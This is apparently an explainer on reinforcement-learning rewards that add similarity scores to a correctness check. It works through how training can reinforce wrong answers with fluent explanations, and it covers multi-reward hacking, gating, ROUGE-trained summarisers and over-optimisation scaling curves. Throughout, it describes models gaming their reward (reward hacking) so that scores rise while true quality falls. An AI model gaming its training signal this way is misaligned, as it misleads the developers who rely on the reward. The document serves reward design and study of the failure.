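# Rewards that combine a correctness check with similarity scores for reasoning: how they are gamed and how to design them

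## What a mixed reward is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a prompt, a scoring rule turns the answer into a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Where a task has a known solution, the scoring rule can simply check, for example, whether a program passes its unit tests or a chosen option matches the answer key. Developers often also want an explanation that a student or a doctor could rely on. No exact check exists for explanations, so they add a graded score for the quality of the reasoning and train on the combined number.

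Take an exam question in pharmacology with four options. The model reasons its way through the question, picks an option, and then writes a rationale, meaning the short statement of reasons that a reader sees beside the answer. The examiners have supplied the correct option, a specimen line of reasoning and a specimen rationale. A typical reward for this task is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_c\,c + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$$

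A mixed reward combines a correctness check with one or more soft scores, which are graded marks between 0 and 1. The correctness check $c$ is 1 if the chosen option matches the key and 0 otherwise. The soft score $s_1$ grades the reasoning, and $s_2$ grades the rationale. The designer fixes the weights $w_c$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ before training starts.

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) built something very close to this. They trained a model on multiple-choice questions from the Italian medical school entrance exam, with stepwise explanations written by tutors. Their reward is a plain sum of four terms: one point for the exact answer, a score for the similarity between the model's explanation and the tutor's, one point for putting the right tags around each part, and a reward for including a non-empty block of thinking.

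### Why designers add soft scores

A correctness check gives very little information about each answer. In the usual setup, as described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), every intermediate step gets zero reward and the finished text gets a single number. A solution that goes wrong in its last line and one that was nonsense from the start both get 0. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that feedback on the outcome alone is too sparse to improve the steps that lead to it.

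A model can also easily pass the check by luck when a question has few options. A random pick on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and it then gets the same reward as a careful derivation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses separate indicators for whether the chain of reasoning is accurate and complete and whether the final answer is right. The usual reward equals the answer indicator alone. The paper argues that answer-only training still favours sound reasoning indirectly. That is plausible where a bad derivation almost never produces the right number, but the link is much weaker with four options.

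There are also qualities that no check on the result can capture. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) observes that a correctness reward specifies what success is but not how to reach it. In its bug-fixing experiment, the prompt told the model to correct the code without rewriting everything from scratch. The model trained only to pass unit tests rewrote it from scratch anyway, and the tests passed.

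### What a soft score measures and what it leaves out

The oldest soft scores, which also require the least computation, count shared words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. ROUGE is a family of measures from research on automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order (*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, 2025).

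Suppose the reference rationale is "the drug lowers blood pressure because it blocks calcium channels", and a model writes "the drug raises blood pressure because it blocks calcium channels". Nine of the ten words match, so ROUGE-1 (the balanced average of precision and recall) is 0.90 and Jaccard is 9/11, or 0.82. Another response is "calcium influx falls, so vessels relax and pressure drops", which is correct and arguably the better explanation. It shares only two words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.21 and its Jaccard is 0.12. Word overlap does not measure meaning, and Pappone and colleagues object to ROUGE as a reward for this reason, since it encourages a model to memorise the reference's key terms.

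Embedding similarity is the common remedy. An encoder network turns text into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so synonyms count as close. BERTScore applies this word by word. As *Re2* (2025) explains, its precision matches each word of the model's text to the most similar word in the reference and averages those similarities, and its recall does the same starting from the reference. Another method embeds each text as a single vector and takes one cosine. Both methods would give the paraphrase about vessels a higher score than ROUGE does.

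The reversed claim would still score well, though. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that semantic similarity, as usually defined, depends mainly on topic and hardly on negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about Fulbright grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale, because an encoder produces similar embeddings for any two explanations of the same kind. Pappone and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, the similarity of the model's text to an average embedding from the dataset, and multiplied the remainder by four to spread the scores from 0 to 1.

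Giving a similarity score more weight can lower the quality of a model's output. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to speak as film characters, using a four-part reward in which BERTScore compared the reply with the original line. The model did well with every weight at 1.0. Raising only the BERTScore weight to 1.2 lowered all three of their quality ratings, which they attributed to "surface-level semantic matching". The paper's main results come from single training runs, so the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain.

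A third option is to have another language model grade the answer. This can catch a "raises" that should be "lowers", at least if the grading model is accurate on the pharmacology. Grading this way is slow and expensive, and it tends to favour long answers. Pappone and colleagues also found training on such grades less stable from run to run than training on embeddings. The grades miss errors that the grading model would make itself and errors that the instructions in its prompt don't cover.

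Finally, a developer can train a dedicated reward model. The standard method takes pairs of responses in which annotators have marked one as better, and trains a network $R_\theta$ to minimise $-\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(\text{better}) - R_\theta(\text{worse})\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. Some reward models grade a complete response, while process reward models grade each step of a solution. What a learned model leaves out depends on its training data. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, and reinforcement learning is designed to change the text they grade. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025)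 because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

### From reward to update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and one complete output sampled from it is a rollout. To decide whether to make a rollout more or less likely, training must compare its reward with a reference value, because a reward of 0.5 is poor on an easy question but excellent on a hard one.

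Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation, a rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

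$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout when the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. To keep the steps small, the objective uses clipping to limit how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. It also includes a penalty that grows with the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts, and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16.

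Suppose the reward is only a correctness check and one of 16 rollouts is right. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the right rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, which is a strong and useful signal. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

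Soft scores fill both gaps, and this is their main technical attraction. Sixteen wrong answers with different soft scores have different rewards, so training has something to work with. What it then reinforces is the wrong answer with the best-scoring explanation. Everything in GRPO is relative to the group, and a rollout needs only to beat its siblings. (Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the effective weights a good deal from those the designer wrote down.)

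### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task better. A formal version compares two quantities: $J(\pi)$, the expected value of the reward that training uses under policy $\pi$, and $J^*(\pi)$, the expected value of the true reward, meaning what the designers care about. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, take over an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, on which the pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

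$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress on the training curve but lowers the true reward. The definition requires only that such a pair exist, not that training end at the worse policy, so Li and colleagues add a stricter notion for combined rewards. Multi-reward hacking occurs when every policy that maximises the combined reward is worse, by the true reward, than some policy with a lower combined reward. This can happen even when each term rewards something reasonable, such as brevity or correctness, solely because of how the terms are added.

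A soft score usually tracks quality at first, so early training improves both. Past some point, further training raises the score but lowers true quality, which is called over-optimisation. The standard precaution is a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move from text on which the score was still a fair guide. The penalty slows over-optimisation but doesn't make the score a better measure of quality.

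### How a wrong answer can outrank a right one

If the weights in the running example are $w_c = 0.4$ and $w_1 = w_2 = 0.3$, a wrong answer can earn more than a right one, even though correctness has the largest single weight. A wrong answer with both soft scores at 0.9 earns $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, while a right answer with both at 0.2 earns $0.4 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.52$. These soft scores are plausible, since the false sentence about calcium channels scored 0.90 on ROUGE-1 and the true one scored 0.21.

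GRPO turns that narrow lead into a difference of sign. Here is a group of four rollouts with a mean reward of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.248:

| Chosen option | Both soft scores | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.8 | 0.88 | +1.41 |
| wrong | 0.9 | 0.54 | +0.04 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| wrong | 0.3 | 0.18 | −1.41 |

Training makes the right answer with the terse explanation slightly less likely and the wrong answer with the eloquent explanation slightly more likely. The effect is tiny here, but nothing corrects it if the pattern recurs over thousands of questions.

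For the general condition, write $s_1^-, s_2^-$ for the soft scores of the wrong rollout and $s_1^+, s_2^+$ for those of the right one. The wrong rollout earns more exactly when

$$w_1(s_1^- - s_1^+) + w_2(s_2^- - s_2^+) > w_c.$$

Each difference is at most 1, so the left side is at most $w_1 + w_2$, and setting $w_c > w_1 + w_2$ rules out every reversal. If the weights add up to 1, the correctness weight must therefore be more than half, and here it is only 0.4. When the wrong rollout leads by the same margin on both soft scores, a reversal requires that margin to exceed $w_c/(w_1+w_2)$, which is two-thirds for these weights. The margin in the example was 0.7.

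Some published rewards fail this test. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions from several kinds of input, scales every term to the range from 0 to 1 and gives accuracy a weight of 4.0. The other terms are format (0.5), thinking (0.5), citations (1.0), evidence (2.0) and grounding (2.0). They total 6.0, so the proportion is the same as 0.4 to 0.6. Format and thinking concern the form of the output, and a trained model would probably earn both on every rollout. The other three terms total 5.0, so a wrong answer would need to lead a correct one by more than 0.8 on their weighted average to score higher. Such a lead may be rare. The weights, which came from a coarse search on validation data, make a reversal possible, but the arithmetic doesn't show that one occurs.

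In practice, how large $w_c$ must be depends on the spread of the soft scores. If no two rollouts for the same question differ by more than $d$ on either soft score, $w_c > d\,(w_1+w_2)$ is enough to keep every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. Raw cosine similarities are fairly harmless because their range is narrow. Pappone and colleagues stretched them over the whole scale to get a usable signal, which removes this protection. Their reward gives one point for an exact answer and up to about one point for the stretched similarity, so the correctness weight is right at the limit of the condition. They acknowledge that terms with different ranges can count unevenly in an unweighted sum, and that the similarity reward could still be gamed.

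Even a reward that passes the test can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for each of two soft scores, and one rollout in a group of eight is right. The right one has soft scores of 0.2 and earns 0.68. Six wrong ones with the same soft scores earn 0.08 each, and a well-written wrong one with soft scores of 0.9 earns 0.36. The right answer earns the most, as the condition guarantees, but the well-written wrong answer also becomes more likely because its reward is above the group mean of 0.19.

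### How the explanation can absorb the effort

The optimiser follows whatever raises the average reward fastest, and that can be the explanation even when no wrong answer ever outranks a right one. Let $p$ be the policy's accuracy and $\bar s_1, \bar s_2$ its average soft scores. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = w_c\,p + w_1\bar s_1 + w_2\bar s_2.$$

With the same weights of 0.4 for correctness and 0.3 for each similarity score, raising both similarity scores by 0.3 adds $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$ to the average reward. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$, so accuracy would have to rise by 45 points to add as much. Similarity is probably also easier to improve, because a model can learn the vocabulary and layout of the reference answers without learning any pharmacology.

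Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 rule out reversals but do not fix this. With them, a gain of 0.3 in soft score still adds 0.12 to the reward, while ten points of accuracy add 0.06. The two gains would be equal at $w_c = 0.75$, but that weight balances the incentives only if both improvements take the same amount of training. Nobody knows in advance how much training one takes relative to the other, and the ratio differs between questions and shifts as the model learns.

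Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that a model can learn the easier part of a mixed reward at the expense of the harder part. They trained models on competition mathematics with one point for the right answer and one point for staying under 4,000 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell as the length reward rose. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and there was a clear effect only at 0.25. A length limit doesn't score reasoning and is easier to satisfy than a similarity target, but the same mechanism applies to similarity scores because it only requires one term to be easier to earn than the other.

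Li and colleagues model this mechanism mathematically with two rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The policy can respond in three ways, one of which earns nothing. The auxiliary-favouring way always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability $\eta$. The primary-favouring way earns both with probability $\eta$; otherwise, it earns the primary reward with probability $\rho$ and never the auxiliary one. $\rho$ therefore represents how manageable the real task is. They prove that if the two rewards count equally and both $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, an idealised, noise-free form of GRPO converges to the auxiliary-favouring way from any starting point, even if the policy mostly attempts the real task at first.

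Unequal weights are easy to put into the same model. With weights $w_P$ and $w_A$, the auxiliary-favouring way has the higher expected reward by

$$(1-\eta)\,(w_A - \rho\, w_P),$$

which is positive whenever $\rho < w_A/w_P$. Give correctness 0.6 and the auxiliary reward 0.4, and the wrong habit wins on every question where an honest attempt succeeds less than two times in three. A smaller auxiliary weight lowers the threshold and never removes it, so sufficiently hard questions always remain on the wrong side. In Li and colleagues' own training runs, too, cutting the weight delayed the takeover and did not reliably prevent it. The model is crude, since real soft scores are graded and most responses earn a bit of everything, but it does explain why tuning the weights is such an unreliable cure.

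### The gate

The obvious alternative is to stop paying for explanations of wrong answers. A gate is a rule that pays the soft score only when the correctness check is passed:

$$R = c\,(w_c + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2).$$

The well-written wrong answer now scores 0 instead of 0.54, while the brief correct answer still scores 0.52. No choice of positive weights can make the wrong answer score higher than the correct one again.

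Designers write the gate in several ways. In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues count the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a set threshold, which also works for checks that are not strictly 0 or 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) multiplies the extra terms by a smooth function that is near zero for wrong answers and larger for right ones. Damani and colleagues multiply the correctness check by the soft score, so they have no weight to choose. In experiments by several of these groups, gated rewards protected accuracy better than plain sums did.

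A gate also shifts the incentive toward correctness, but mostly while the model is weak. If $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ now stand for the average soft scores among right answers, the expected reward at accuracy $p$ is $p\,(w_c + w_1\bar s_1 + w_2\bar s_2)$. Suppose both soft scores are 0.4 and the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ten more points of accuracy add 0.064 to the reward at any level of $p$. Raising both soft scores by 0.3 adds $0.18\,p$, which is 0.036 at 20% accuracy and 0.09 at 50%. The accuracy gain therefore adds more until the model gets about 36% of the questions right, and the better explanation adds more after that.

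Gating the soft score on a correct answer makes the signal sparse again. If all sixteen answers in a group are wrong, all sixteen rewards are zero, and the model learns nothing from the group, even if some of the reasoning was promising. Designers who added soft scores to help the model learn from hard questions therefore lose that benefit on those questions. The soft score also keeps all its defects among correct answers, so a rationale that says "raises" instead of "lowers" still scores 0.9. Lucky guesses pass the gate too. On a four-option question, a policy that guesses and then writes fluently in the vocabulary of the reference explanation is rewarded for both the answer and the explanation one time in four.

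## Early cases: summaries trained on word overlap, and the over-optimisation curve

Researchers in automatic summarisation found problems with similarity scores well before mixed rewards became common. A summary has no single correct answer to check against, so they trained models on a similarity score alone, and readers sometimes liked the summaries less as the score went up. Researchers at OpenAI later tracked how this happens as optimisation continues and fitted curves to it. The models in both sets of studies are long out of date, but the curves are still the usual starting point for research on over-optimisation.

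### A summariser trained on ROUGE-L

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent neural network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The dataset pairs about 287,000 training articles with short summaries written by people. The reward was ROUGE-L, one of the overlap measures Lin proposed in *ROUGE* (2004) for evaluating summaries.

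ROUGE-L turns the longest common subsequence of two texts (shared words in the same order, gaps allowed) into a score. Suppose the subsequence has $L$ words, the reference has $m$ and the model's text has $n$. Recall is $L/m$, precision is $L/n$, and their balanced average is

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman." "Police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in the same order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, although it reverses who killed whom.

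For each article the network wrote two summaries. It sampled one, $y^s$, from its predicted word probabilities, and it built the other, $\hat y$, by taking the likeliest word at every step. With $r$ as the ROUGE-L score and $x$ as the article, the loss to minimise was

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1}, x).$$

Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the likeliest-word summary, and less likely if it scored lower. The likeliest-word summary is the baseline here, as the group average is in GRPO.

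Paulus and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised training, which maximises the likelihood of the human summary, and with a mixture of the two. Five crowd workers rated the summaries of 100 test articles without knowing which model had written them.

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability (1–10) | Relevance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
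| Overlap only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on word overlap alone gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. Relevance also fell, so the loss of readability did not bring better content.

One test article reported that Jenson Button had failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The overlap-trained model wrote "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", followed by fragments such as "In 11 races" and "And". Lewis Hamilton, not Button, had out-qualified Rosberg. The overlap-trained model's summary still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-only model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

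Fragments can raise the score because of how $F$ is calculated. Adding a word to a summary always raises the denominator by 1, and raises the numerator by 2 if the word extends the common subsequence. The expected score therefore rises whenever the chance of a match is greater than about $F/2$. The overlap-trained model averaged 0.39, so an extra word needed only a one-in-five chance of matching, whether or not it belonged to a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence.

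### Why the likelihood term helped

The mixed objective adds the supervised loss back in:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma)L_{ml}, \qquad L_{ml} = -\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x).$$

Here $y^*$ is the human summary. The network is given the article and the human summary up to some word, and the loss grows when it assigns the next word a low probability. Minimising this loss makes the network a language model of human summaries. People rarely write strings of fragments, so a network that starts to favour them predicts human sentences less well, and its likelihood loss rises. The likelihood loss therefore supplied the fluency term that ROUGE-L lacks.

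Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, which gives the likelihood term a weight of only 0.0016. That weight is a poor guide to the term's influence because $\gamma$ also corrects for the large difference in size between the two losses. The mixed model kept about two-fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L and got the highest human ratings of the three models.

The model trained with both terms still made things up. Its summary of the Bahrain article claimed that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. The likelihood term fixed the fault that readers noticed most, but it did not stop the fabrication, because both terms reward resemblance to a human summary and neither checks statements against the article.

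### Better similarity scores in 2019

ROUGE had a good record as an evaluation measure but failed as a reward. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) attribute this to researchers having validated it on whole systems, which it ranks reliably when scores are averaged over many articles. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that can tell which of several summaries of the same article is better.

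They tested that ability on 2,500 human-rated summaries of 500 articles. The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the human ratings was only 0.27. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L picked out as good, 39% were good according to the raters. Cosine similarity between vectors from BERT, an early language model used as an encoder, was barely better, with a correlation of 0.31.

Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the human ratings, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings of held-out summaries. A summariser trained on this reward scored a point lower on ROUGE-L than the same system trained on ROUGE-L, but its average human rating was higher, at 2.20 out of 3 compared with 1.75. The comparison used only 20 articles and three raters, but the difference is large for a three-point scale.

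*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) kept the reference summary but replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their embeddings. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, judges found the BERTScore summaries more fluent than those of the ROUGE-plus-likelihood recipe in 54% of comparisons and less fluent in 32%. The share of five-word sequences that were repeats also fell, from about 67% to 22%. The 67% figure is for the older recipe without the filter that Paulus and colleagues had used to block repeats.

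Li, Lei and colleagues concluded that BERTScore needs no likelihood term to keep text readable, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. For the reference "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro", a summary ending in "yes to euro euro" scored 95.05, while a fluent one ending in "yes to adopting euro" scored 90.38. The judges also never compared the new models with one trained on likelihood alone, so the study shows that BERTScore is a better reward than ROUGE-L, but not that either improves on supervised training.

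A third group, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), moved away from similarity to a reference. *Answers Unite!* made questions by blanking out names in the source article, and scored a summary by how well a question-answering model could use the summary to fill the blanks. It combined two such scores with ROUGE-L, weighted either equally or to fit 50 human-rated samples, and used the total to train a summariser that had already had supervised training. Three people rated this summariser's summaries of 50 articles.

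| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The ROUGE-L row repeats the 2017 result in a more extreme form, even though the loss included a likelihood term. The last two rows are directly relevant to designing rewards with several terms. Scialom and colleagues calculated the same fitted total, 136.4, for both models, yet readers rated them a full point apart on readability. The equal-weights version put a larger share of its weight on ROUGE-L, which they suspect made its text less readable.

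They also argue that a better reward no longer needs the likelihood term to keep text readable. But they used $\gamma = 0.5$ for the question-answering rewards, which gives the likelihood term far more weight than the 0.0016 that Paulus and colleagues gave it. Some of the readability therefore probably comes from the likelihood term.

### Human preferences as the reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them and optimised a summariser against it. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

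They then tested the effect of optimising harder against such a reward. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained a series of policies with increasing amounts of optimisation and had labellers compare the outputs with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the labellers' preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. When they selected summaries by ROUGE instead, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

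ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs written by supervised models, but only about 50%, or chance level, of pairs written by the model trained on human feedback. A developer who validates a similarity score on an untrained policy's outputs may therefore overestimate how useful it will be later in training.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

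To plot quality against the amount of optimisation, one needs a measure of that amount. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the policy $\pi_0$ it started as:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate the divergence, we sample outputs from the trained policy and average the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is now than at the start of training. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. At 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a typical output is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable as before.

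The KL penalty uses the same ratio. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$ from the reward of each summary, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the outputs close to the text the reward model was trained on and stops the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Measuring such a curve in detail with human labels is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a model. They treated the scores of a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy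 and tracked the policy's gold score as optimisation proceeded.

They used two optimisation methods, best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. The PPO runs mostly had no KL penalty.

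Gao and colleagues plot results against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves like an ordinary distance. With the starting gold score set to zero, these two curves fitted the data:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values for them. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it is probably inaccurate very close to that point.

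### Where the curves peak

Setting the derivative to zero gives each peak. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which is a KL of 6.25 or about 1,400 samples. The whole gain is gone at $d = 5$, but reaching that distance would take around 200 billion samples, so nobody over-optimises this far with best-of-$n$ in practice.

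Nothing similar slows the growth of KL in reinforcement learning, where it rises roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, again invented, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, a KL of about 20. The peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so if the true ratio were only 10% higher, the peak would move to a KL of 33. Estimating the coefficients from a short pilot run and stopping at the computed peak is therefore risky, and a developer without a gold model would still need people to judge samples during training.

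### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size and only $\beta$ fell, so a policy trained against a bigger proxy improved about as much early on and lost less later.

More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons improved the proxy, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

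A larger policy gained less, since it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They also considered why the gold score falls, and random error in the proxy is not enough to explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among responses selected for a high proxy score, a share $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of the apparent gain is real. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real, and more optimisation still improves quality. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. For example,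 if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

The gold model is also imperfect. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, it scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and a response about potholes at 0.55. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not any further gap between those labels and what people want.

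### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL that the policy may spend, the achievable gain in gold reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

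The reasoning treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it produces a KL divergence $K$ of about $\log n$, so the gain grows as $\sqrt K$. But $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses, so the gain can't exceed that of the best among them. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow at the same rate as $\log M$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

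They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The early $\sqrt K$ rise that Gao and colleagues found fits the new theory. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% and did slightly better with noisy labels, so it is less certain that the growth follows a square root than that it is slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

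The new law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it, for which the older curves are still needed. In the theory, the proxy is the best estimate that the data allow, so optimising it too hard leads to a plateau rather than a decline. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-$n$ and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy or use human preferences.

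Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used human ratings in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They derived a gain of the form $A\sqrt{K} + BK$, where $K$ is the KL divergence, and estimated $A$ and $B$ from items that several people had rated. This formula has the same shape as the best-of-$n$ curve. Their forecasts beat simpler ones on held-out items, but only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and picking the better of two samples gives a KL divergence of 0.19. The results are good evidence about the very beginning of the curve with real people, but they don't reach the peak.

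Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it deteriorates in a similar way at high KL. However, an imperfect proxy does not always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every output too high by the same amount. It still ranks every output correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

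### Rewards without a correctness check

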